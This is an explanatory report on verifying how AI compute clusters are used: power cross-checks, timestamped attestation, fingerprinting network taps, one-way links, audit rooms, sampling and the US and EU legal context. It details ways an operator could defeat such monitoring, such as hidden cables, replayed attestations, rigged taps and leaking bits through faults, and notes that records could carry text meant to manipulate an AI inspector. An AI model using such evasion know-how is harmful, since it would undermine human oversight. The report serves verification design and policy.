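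An independent measurement can expose a false reading or an unmetered cable, and power is an obvious thing to measure because chips can't compute without it. If the rack meters add up to 90 megawatts, the cooling takes 20, and the building's supply carries 125, then 15 megawatts are unaccounted for. The comparison works only if the operator can't alter both figures in the same place, so a second meter adds little if both meters report through one of the operator's servers.

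Power measurements are also better at exposing large lies than small ones. Even Lucid Computing's target allows an error of up to 10% when estimating the amount of computing from power.

### Attestation without a challenge

An overseer may also want to know whether a machine is running the software that the operator declared. In ordinary attestation, the overseer sends a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. A security chip in the machine computes a hash of the software and signs it together with the nonce. The overseer can tell that the answer is fresh because no earlier answer could contain that nonce.

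An outward-facing diode blocks the nonce that the receiver would send to the cluster. Without a new nonce for each answer, the operator could save one good answer and send it every day, long after changing the software.

A trusted clock can replace the nonce. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, allows for timestamps in its 2023 general architecture for attestation. Engineers there have also discussed Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation, in which the machine regularly signs a statement of its software and the current time, and sends it without waiting for a challenge. An overseer that allows a one-minute delay would accept a statement signed at 12:00 if it arrived by 12:01, and reject it if it arrived later.

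The scheme has circulated as an IETF draft, which is a working document and not a standard. An operator and overseer who wanted to use it would have to settle many of the details themselves.

The clock would be the main difficulty. If someone could set it forward, the machine could sign statements for the coming week while it still ran the approved software, and those statements would be worthless as evidence. Ordinary drift is also a problem. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so under a one-minute limit, genuine statements would start to be rejected after about five weeks. Correcting the clock usually requires a time signal received by radio or over a network, which opens a narrow inbound path. The overseer could instead install a better clock in a sealed box and check it during visits.

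Timestamps can't replace every kind of challenge. In a memory challenge, a device queries a machine about the contents of its memory and times the answer, because data stored elsewhere takes longer to fetch. According to Cankaya, reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, and fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. To measure a difference this small, the device would have to be inside the building, whether the link out of the building was one-way or two-way.

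Even a fresh attestation covers only what the security chip measured, and the overseer has to trust the company that made the chip. A domestic regulator might accept this. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to, because each would have to believe that commercial suppliers could resist pressure from foreign governments and their own.

### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose relies much less on data the cluster produces about its own activity. To use a cluster, people outside have to send instructions in and get results out. If network taps fingerprint all of that traffic, the overseer can later ask the operator to account for any part of it.

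The design is for clusters that serve customers over the internet. A reply to a customer would pass through it like this:

1. The reply leaves a server inside the cluster and reaches the gateway before the datacenter encrypts it for the internet. The gateway therefore sees readable text. (If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway fingerprints the encrypted version, and the operator has to keep the keys.)
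2. An active warden overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide information and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, devices from both sides generate them jointly.
3. A processor that the overseer trusts computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets.
4. The hash leaves on its own fiber. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy, which it compares with a hash computed from its own record of the traffic.
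5. The operator's equipment re-sends the hash on a schedule of its own, which prevents the overseer's processor from signaling through the timing. Another splitter lets the overseer's processor check that the operator hasn't changed anything.
6. Both sides store the hash and note when it arrived. The operator keeps the original traffic in case the overseer asks about it.

Cankaya has the receivers add the timestamps because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could carry hidden information. None of the six steps requires a message from the overseer's office, so the final stretch of fiber could run through a diode.

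Hashes would work well for detecting altered records. If an operator changes a stored reply, it will no longer match its hash. Replaying an old hash wouldn't help, because the overseer's own processor computes hashes from the live traffic and can check what the operator forwards. The overseer will also notice if the hashes stop arriving.

But a matching hash doesn't prove that the contents are true. If the reply contains a chip temperature, the hash fixes which temperature the operator sent, but the chip may have been hotter. The gateway also can't detect work that stays inside the cluster, so a forbidden training run could go unnoticed until the operator tried to move the model out or use it from outside.

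Fingerprints can also reveal secrets if they aren't designed carefully. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anyone can guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matches. Language model output often goes to customers one token at a time, in packets whose other contents may be predictable. If they are, an overseer could hash the packet for each of the about 200,000 possible tokens and find the one that was sent.

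Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip computing 200 trillion hashes per second could guess any sequence of up to about four tokens within a month. It could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text, because only some tokens are likely to follow others. The researchers recommend sending at least 10 tokens at a time or hashing many packets together. Telemetry would need the same precaution, since a temperature reading with 1,000 possible values is easier to guess than a token.

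Hashing packets together would also save capacity on the link. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a 100,000-chip cluster sends 200 million tokens per second, each in its own packet. Sending one hash per packet would take about 51 gigabits per second, while sending one for every 100 packets would take about half a gigabit per second.

The operator would have to store far more than the overseer. In the same worst case, a year of outgoing traffic comes to about 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a datacenter. They expect compression and less wasteful packaging to reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

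### Why the design has no chip that both sides must trust

Building one hashing chip that both the operator and the overseer trusted would be simpler, but Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes the taps as a critical point of failure for both parties. The operator could rig a tap to send fingerprints of invented traffic, and the overseer could rig one to leak the operator's data.

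Ruling this out by inspecting a chip is extremely difficult. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage would be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Nobody can patch this kind of sabotage once the chip is installed.

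Nuclear arms control provides the best practical evidence. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust for checking warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Some of those systems only had to release a yes-or-no answer about a warhead. Securing a gateway that handles hundreds of gigabits per second is harder, so AI verifiers have little reason to expect more success with a shared chip.

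Cankaya and colleagues therefore let each side bring its own processors, and use splitters so that each can watch the other's. In the simplest splitter, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibers so that light passes from one to the other. This splitter has no circuits or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can pull one out without warning and take it to a laboratory.

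This reduces the problem of trust but doesn't remove it, because each side still has to secure its own processors, including the ones that turn the split light back into data. Cankaya writes that hardening the supply chain for these processors can take years, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust the result. FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, should help because a saboteur at the factory can't know what the buyer will use them for.

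The two sides also need to decide what happens when their results disagree. A mismatched hash could mean that someone cheated or that a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. If the overseer treats every fault as a violation, the agreement won't last long, but if it dismisses them, a cheater can blame the equipment. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating the rest. He also lists the alarm that signals a mismatch as an unsolved problem, because a dishonest party would have reason to block or fake it.

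### How close is a working device?

When Cankaya and colleagues published their design in April 2026, they had built only a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. But they calculate that 12 hashing circuits, taking up about 13% of an FPGA already on sale, could process roughly 410 gigabits per second. A small demonstration would need one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results.

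The German stock exchange already has 60 similar devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American service providers use a passive probe for lawful interception. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* presents trading networks as a precedent for monitoring people who may be trying to hide what they do. Trading networks are good evidence that taps can keep up with fast traffic and produce records that hold up in legal disputes. But a stock exchange controls its own devices and the building they are in, while an overseer's taps would be in a building owned by the AI operator suspected of cheating.

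The parts should be cheap. From DeepSeek's published figures on serving its models, Cankaya estimates that 256 chips would send customers about 0.77 gigabits per second, or about 600 gigabits for 200,000 chips. He then allows for 100 times as much traffic and prices the main components:

150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

This is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 datacenter. Even if the parts cost ten times as much as Cankaya estimates, the expense would be trivial. Cankaya's estimate doesn't include engineers, guards or inspections, which would probably cost more than the parts. It also depends on how much other traffic crosses the edge of a real datacenter, which Cankaya considers an open question.

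Reliability could matter more to the operator than the price. The cluster's outside traffic has to pass through the gateway, so a failure would cut the cluster off. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day from customers. Operators would presumably want a spare gateway, which would also need monitoring.

Training clusters are harder to cover than clusters that serve customers, because most of their traffic stays inside the cluster. Cankaya suggests either drawing the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster or tapping its internal links. There is far too much internal traffic to record in full. Cankaya calculates that the links connecting one group of 256 chips to other groups could carry about 205 terabits per second. He would put a splitter on each of these fibers and use an optical switch to connect a randomly chosen fiber to a processor. Sampling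 0.01% of the traffic this way would leave about 20 gigabits per second to process, and would cost roughly $25,000 for a group of chips worth $12 million.

A splitter takes some of the light that a link needs to work. Diverting 10% of the light weakens the main signal by about 0.46 decibels. Cankaya calculates that the longer-range fibers between groups of servers can tolerate this loss, but the cheaper short-range fibers inside a group usually can't. He also argues, based on measurements of the fiber links in Meta's datacenters, that a loss of 0.5 decibels would noticeably raise the failure rate across a large fleet. Corning, which makes fiber-optic equipment, tested its own tap modules on 400-gigabit links and warns that the other connectors along a real cable route add to the loss. One kind of connector can add a loss of 0.6 decibels, or about 13% of the remaining light.

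Copper cables are a bigger obstacle because nobody can split an electrical signal passively. A tap has to read the signal electronically and may have to retransmit it, and Cankaya expects that nobody could manufacture such a device for at least a year. Newer systems use copper for more of the connections within a rack. Google's pods can contain over 9,000 chips, so if the only internal taps were between pods, an entire frontier training run could finish without sending data through one.

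The engineering firm Amodo Design has compared different types of tap and is studying whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions at the speeds AI clusters use. Its results will largely determine whether overseers could soon monitor a cluster's internal network or only its boundary.

Amodo has also tested a complementary method, the memory wipe, on NVIDIA H200 chips. A wipe fills all of a machine's storage with random data and checks that the data are there, which leaves no room for an undeclared model. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write, or about 43 minutes without the disks. An operator might accept this at the end of a training run but is unlikely to accept it every week.

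No public demonstration of the complete gateway seems to have followed the April paper. The closest later effort is a trial that Lucid Computing is still planning. The company would install monitoring equipment on two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its clusters. A device in the cluster would compare power readings, network measurements and attestations with a signed list of declared jobs, then issue a chained receipt without keeping copies of the traffic. Unlike Cankaya and colleagues' design, Lucid Computing's relies partly on security features built into commercial chips, so it would suit a regulator or a customer better than a rival state.

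The most valuable part of the trial may be the attempt to break the system. The institute will choose the attacks, which include faking power readings and attestations, and Lucid won't see the test plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid expects the work to take 18 months and acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

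### Another cable, and someone to look for it

Boundary fingerprints provide very little assurance if the cluster has another way to communicate. MIRI writes that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. One unrecorded fiber would let an operator send instructions in and results out while the gateway produced correct fingerprints of everything else. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their whole design depends on the assumption that no such channel exists, and they leave the problem of leaks through radio, power lines or heat to other work.

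Somebody therefore has to guard the site, which takes much more continuing work than a diode that an operator installs and then mostly leaves alone. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check the splitters and other optical parts at random intervals. He suggests that guards and inspectors come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another, since either side might try to recruit them.

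The guards wouldn't have to be perfect. A state that wants to be seen keeping an agreement has to avoid detection every time, because the overseer needs to succeed only once. If each inspection had a 10% chance of finding an illicit cable, the chance that at least one of 20 inspections would find it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But this assumes that the inspections are independent, and a cable hidden inside a wall that nobody opens could go undetected through all 20.

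Physical security also seems to be the area with the least progress. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo's review of the field rates both tap installation and physical security as "not on track", although the underlying algorithms have advanced considerably. Cankaya's open questions also include how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. A power cable could carry hidden signals, so both sides would have to agree even to plugging in the tap.

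## Can an audit work if the auditor can send nothing in?

An audit can work without an inbound path to the training cluster, but the overseer's choice of what to check still has to reach someone at the site. Suppose an overseer has only an outbound feed, which shows that a row of racks drew unusually little power on Tuesday night. The overseer can't query the cluster to find out why, or demand the detailed records behind the totals for an hour the operator didn't expect. If it later decides it needs network readings as well as power, it can't change what the sensors report. The operator could do all of this on request, but it would then control the answers and have time to prepare them.

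### Why the sample has to be a surprise

Nobody could examine everything a large cluster does, so an auditor has to check a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor draws n records at random, then:

chance of drawing at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and the auditor draws 300, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya calculates that drawing only 100 would lower it to 63%. If 0.1% are false, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to draw about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

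The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so the sample doesn't have to grow with the cluster. An auditor who samples 300 records learns about as much whether the cluster has produced a hundred thousand or ten million.

But the formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the auditor will draw. An operator that knew all 300 could falsify only other records, and the auditor would find nothing. If it could predict 250 of the 300, only the other 50 could expose it, and the chance of catching it would fall to about 39%. Election auditors have the same problem. A backer of one public source of random numbers told Verdict, a technology news site, that people who can predict which districts auditors will review can tamper with the others.

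Random sampling works only if the auditor can recognize a false record after drawing it. If the checks catch only half of the false records drawn, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If one record in a million shows a forbidden job, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise using methods based on sampling. Sampling works best for rules that an operator would have to break many times, as it probably would during a large training run.

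Advance notice weakens some audits more than others. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, describes IAEA inspections as hardly surprising, because the standard safeguards agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for some and a week for others. A week's notice would barely weaken an audit of records if the overseer already held hash commitments to them, since the operator could no longer change the records undetected. It would weaken a search for an unrecorded cable much more, because someone could remove the cable in an afternoon.

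### An audit room with its own way in

Cankaya would give the overseer a way to ask questions without connecting it to the cluster. His system overview follows an audit from start to finish:

1. Both sides receive the network taps' fingerprints of the cluster's traffic. Alongside the stored traffic, the operator keeps a manifest, which is a list of what it says the traffic contains.
2. The overseer chooses some of the fingerprints and sends this challenge into an isolated audit room at the operator's site, over a separate one-way link.
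3. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the relevant part of the manifest, and details such as software versions that affect how the computation runs.
4. Computers in the room check the traffic against the fingerprints and the manifest. They then rerun the computation to see whether it gives the same result.
5. The computers screen the work for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model.
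6. They compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. The agreed verdict goes to both sides. If there is no problem, it might contain only the fingerprints that the overseer had asked about.

This would restore most of what the overseer loses with an outbound-only feed. The overseer could choose samples without warning and follow up a suspicious record by challenging the ones around it. It could also ask new questions about old traffic by sending new screening software to the audit room, without changing the taps.

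The room would hold at least three small sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the overseer and one by a third party. Each would use different hardware and software, so that a single flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that neither side can fully inspect, so Cankaya would have a simple, trusted computer give the powerful one the inputs but not the answer that the operator claimed. Without that answer, the powerful computer can't fake a match.

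The incoming link would be a data diode facing into the room. Splitters would let the operator read everything that enters and check that no light comes back.

If the operator can't produce the requested traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, or the computers in the room disagree with one another, the two sides have to investigate. A rigged computer could use deliberate disagreements to leak one bit at a time, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

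The training cluster may therefore have no inbound path, but the oversight system does have a narrow, monitored one that ends in the audit room. The NCSC's warning against pairs of opposite diodes applies here too, because a malicious challenge might take over a computer that reads it. That computer would be in a room with model weights and customer data, where Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. But it would have no connection to the machines that run the cluster, and an attacker would still have to get the data past the cross-checks on the way out. The room might also be as small as three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a datacenter.

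A challenge needs very little capacity. Choosing 300 records from a million takes about 20 bits per record, or 6,000 bits in total. New screening software is a bigger risk because a program is much longer and much harder to check than a list of numbers. The room could be built to run only programs that both sides have signed, but the operator would still have to review each one before signing it.

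The operator also has to find out which records to fetch. If the cluster's own machines fetched them, the list of those records would be an inbound message to the cluster. Keeping the recorded traffic on separate machines would avoid this.

Interpreting the records may be the hardest part of the audit. A computer can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud takes judgment. Cankaya suggests using AI agents as inspectors, and cites a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The records could contain text written to manipulate the inspector, and he lists resistance to such attacks as an open problem. He also hasn't settled how to load data and instructions into the room securely.

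### Other ways to get an answer

Several other arrangements would let an overseer ask questions. They differ in what enters the operator's site and which parties each side has to trust.

| Arrangement | What enters the operator's site | Who or what must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit room | Challenges and screening software, into the room only | Each side's own computers, the optical parts and the guards |
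| Resident inspectors | People, and perhaps their equipment | The inspectors' discretion and independence |
| Physical media | Drives or printed requests | Couriers, encryption and whoever loads the drives |
| Public random numbers | A number that anyone can look up | The publisher of the numbers |
| Confidential computing | The overseer's test programs and data | The chip maker and whoever guards the chips |
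| Neutral datacenter | A request for records | The shared site's staff, hardware and host country |

**Resident inspectors** can ask follow-up questions in person and notice things that no sensor covers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that inspectors would learn few secrets by walking through a datacenter, since they would mostly see the layout, hardware and cables. But there are already millions of AI chips, too many to inspect often, so Harack and colleagues would use inspectors to check a site at the start, recheck hardware after repairs, and make random visits.

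In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that the evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It recommends that they first assess how companies monitor and restrict their own AI agents, and whether the companies' models are aligned. These evaluators could question staff about a suspicious training log, though their main job would not be to account for every chip.

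OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

The overseer also has to trust the evaluators' independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. The operator has to trust the evaluators with its secrets, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can wipe a person's memory the way they can wipe a computer's.

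**Physical media** can carry records out and questions in. For sites with no network connection, Harack and colleagues suggest delivering encrypted data and the decryption keys separately, so that a thief would need to intercept both. The operator could use new drives each time so that no drive had to come back in. An overseer could send its list of 300 records on paper, which can't carry a software attack unless someone types it into a computer. Exchanging records and questions this way is slow but would suit a monthly audit.

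**Public random numbers** can determine the sample without a private message from the overseer. NIST runs a randomness beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. NIST lists audits among the beacon's uses because it can prevent auditors from biasing the selection and keep the people they audit from knowing it in advance. *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness* presents a working prototype that Chile's main audit agency, the Contraloría General de la República, can use to make selections that outsiders can verify.

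For an AI cluster, the overseer would need to hold the commitments before the beacon published the number that picked the sample. Otherwise, the operator could use the number to see which records would be checked and alter them before committing. Picking the sample this way would also protect the operator, because the overseer could not choose records to obtain particular secrets or to signal to malicious software in the cluster.

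NIST notes that a selected item may turn out to be unavailable, so auditors have to plan for replacements. If the operator might be dishonest, auditors should still count the missing item as a failure after replacing it. Otherwise, the operator could lose any record that would incriminate it. A beacon's random numbers only select the records, so somebody still has to examine them, and the auditor can't use the beacon to ask follow-up questions.

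**Confidential computing** uses features built into a chip to protect data while the chip processes it and to attest which software is running. The overseer could send a test program to the operator's machines and receive the result without seeing the data. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 chips already have these features, so this could start fairly soon.

But sending in the program would open an inbound path, and if the program ran on the training cluster, the diode would no longer keep outsiders' software off the cluster. The protection may also fail against a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that physical access to the hardware could defeat the protection. Like ordinary attestation, this approach would therefore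 suit a domestic regulator better than rival states.

### The neutral datacenter

Harack and colleagues propose moving the audit to a second datacenter, preferably in a neutral country, that both sides would inspect, monitor and control together. The operator's own datacenter would produce commitments to its work, using either confidential computing or special network hardware. The operator would later send the underlying records, encrypted, to the second datacenter, and the overseer would send its tests there. Computers at that site would check the records against the commitments, run the tests, give both sides the results and delete the sensitive data.

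This would keep the overseer's software away from the cluster, but the operator's secrets would have to leave the building. A link capped at 250,000 bits per second could carry 300 one-megabyte records in under three hours. But rerunning the work also requires the model, and a terabyte of weights would take about a year to send over the same link. A courier would probably have to carry the weights, and the operator would then rely on encryption and the neutral site's guards to protect its most valuable asset.

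Cankaya would keep even encrypted data on site, but recognizes that every facility would then need its own audit room, and that each room is another place where data could leak. A few shared sites would be easier to guard but would need a secure way to move data between buildings.

An on-site room seems better for an operator that mainly fears losing its weights. An overseer may prefer neutral ground because the operator, or its government, could tamper with a room on its own territory or seize the overseer's secret tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers at the neutral site if someone attacked it.

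Harack and colleagues would also allow human assessors to settle cases that automated tests can't. An assessor would examine the data inside the neutral site and send out a single bit, compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from far outside. The assessor might then have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years. Harack and colleagues also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, though they think this would be unworkable in most cases. Microsoft and Huawei offer milder precedents, since both already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

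Harack and colleagues think rules about computing in datacenters could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They also write that the security problems of a neutral datacenter have no publicly known robust solution. Cutting the site off from outside networks would help protect the data but make remote monitoring harder for either side. Their scheme also can't fully verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, as AI agents routinely do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors rerunning work in a mutually trusted datacenter, but calls such infrastructure "a tall order".

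Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for either kind of audit site. They show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so an operator could prove that a declared model had produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. The proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen passes a day. If all of those passes were correctly reported, the overseer could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all passes were misreported.

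For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or only 0.5% of a 200,000-chip cluster. But nobody has worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside such a proof. The overseer would also need a way to choose the passes unpredictably.

### From an alarm to a response

An outbound feed can raise an alarm, but it can't stop a training run. Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: when the operator acts, when it commits to a record, when the overseer checks that record, and when someone enforces the rule. Overseers want these moments close together because the operator might be breaking the rules in the meantime. Operators may want them further apart so that their data is less sensitive by the time anyone examines it.

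How much a delay matters depends on how long the violation lasts. In a 90-day training run, an alarm in the first week would leave more than 80 days to respond. A fraud campaign that took an hour would be over before an inspector could reach the site. The overseer could still uncover it later, and Cankaya wants old records kept so that auditors can recheck them with better software. The prospect of being caught by future tests may deter operators from cheating, but later detection can't undo the fraud or recall copies of a forbidden model.

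Some proposals would give the hardware a built-in way to stop a run. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need permission from a remote licensing system to run at full capability. Permission sent over a network would need an inbound path to the cluster, which the diode is meant to prevent.

Without such hardware, people have to respond, and they need a law or treaty that lets them act. Baker and colleagues separate enforcement from verification, as in the nuclear system, where the IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. GovAI recommends that AI companies and their evaluators set up clear routes for escalating concerns.

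Agreeing beforehand on how to respond if the link goes silent would save time. Otherwise, an operator could spend weeks of a 90-day run insisting that the link was only broken. For AI hardware in sealed containers, Harack and colleagues suggest that losing contact for a set number of seconds could automatically require a new inspection. An oversight link could have a similar rule, with a longer limit to allow for ordinary faults.

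## Who could require such a link, and who would hold the data?

A legislature could order AI companies to install an outbound oversight link, and a regulator might be able to do so under its existing powers. The main AI laws in the United States and Europe rely instead on published documents, incident reports, audits and access to models. Some proposals from late 2026 would need faster and more independent information, and the link could supply part of it.

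### What the laws require instead

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection as further duties. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether rules centered on disclosure are enough to address catastrophic risks.

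New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must also summarize the risks of internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

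These reports depend on what the developer notices. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident, and so has to be reported as one, only if it leads to death or injury.

Telemetry would be more useful for deciding which developers the New York law covers. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later rounds of training. It also covers a developer that has only started a run but intends to pass the threshold. Developers calculate the total themselves, and chip counts, utilization and job records would give the state a second estimate.

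The Act gives rule-making authority to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. That authority probably does not extend to requiring live data from a cluster, since the Act's main duties concern frameworks and reports. A company would likely challenge such a rule in court.

Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to requiring independent checks. Its SB 315 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no such requirement in the other two states. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that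 their processes work.

A live feed would cover training runs that begin and end between two annual audits, as a 90-day run could. But according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The auditor would therefore need cluster data only if the framework included a commitment that could be checked against it, for example that no run above a certain size starts without the board's approval. Even then, the state could require the developer to keep signed logs on site for the auditor to read. That would be simpler than a live feed and expose less data, but it wouldn't warn anyone during the run.

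The EU AI Act gives officials stronger powers to investigate. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computing they used for training and how long it took, and telemetry could help check those figures. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself and request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. That wording might cover a temporary feed during a particular investigation. But Article 92 is about access to a model, and reading it as a power to monitor a cluster continuously would be a stretch.

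US federal policy is formally voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By then, most training is over. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Officials could conceivably use similar pressure to obtain telemetry. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily find out what companies already share.

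In September, six AI companies made another voluntary commitment, agreeing to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The auditor could use a feed to confirm that the monitoring stayed on between visits. But the accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

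### What a feed could add to current proposals

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five elements for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as public releases. Companies would also host evaluators with "roughly employee-like access". Amodei argues that voluntary measures can't fully solve the problem because the public could be at risk if even one company defected.

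A feed would help most in enforcing the authority to block training. A government can't block a run it doesn't know about, and a company that had decided to break the rules probably wouldn't file a risk assessment first. Power and utilization readings could show that a large run had started without an assessment.

A feed would be much less useful for checking compliance with another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait. A model helping a researcher design its successor uses the chips in much the same way as one helping a customer write software, so the feed's totals would not reveal a breach. An evaluator inside the company, who could talk to the researchers and read their requests, would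 be far more likely to detect one.

Embedded evaluators weaken the general case for a link because they can read the logs on site. Anthropic has given outside evaluators permanent access since September, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). A link would mainly serve overseers who are off site, or who worry that the company might one day ask the evaluators to leave.

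David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", where established companies shape rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs can absorb the rules' fixed costs, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses use.

This objection is weaker for oversight links, as long as the duty applies only to very large clusters. The equipment costs very little next to such a cluster, and startups seldom own one. But large companies could still shape the technical details of the rules to suit themselves. They employ most of the people who can interpret training logs, so they would strongly influence which readings the law required, and might well favor readings that are easy to supply and reveal very little. Exempting small operators also leaves a gap. VandeHei and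 Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and a feed from the largest clusters would not cover those.

Other AI leaders have called for limits that telemetry could not measure. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Applying those limits would require testing the models. Telemetry would be much better suited to checking a limit on the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at MIRI, propose such a limit as part of an international agreement led by the United States and China. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

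None of this is close to becoming law. VandeHei and Allen write that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, there was no new statute. Democrats, who have promised to prioritize AI regulation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

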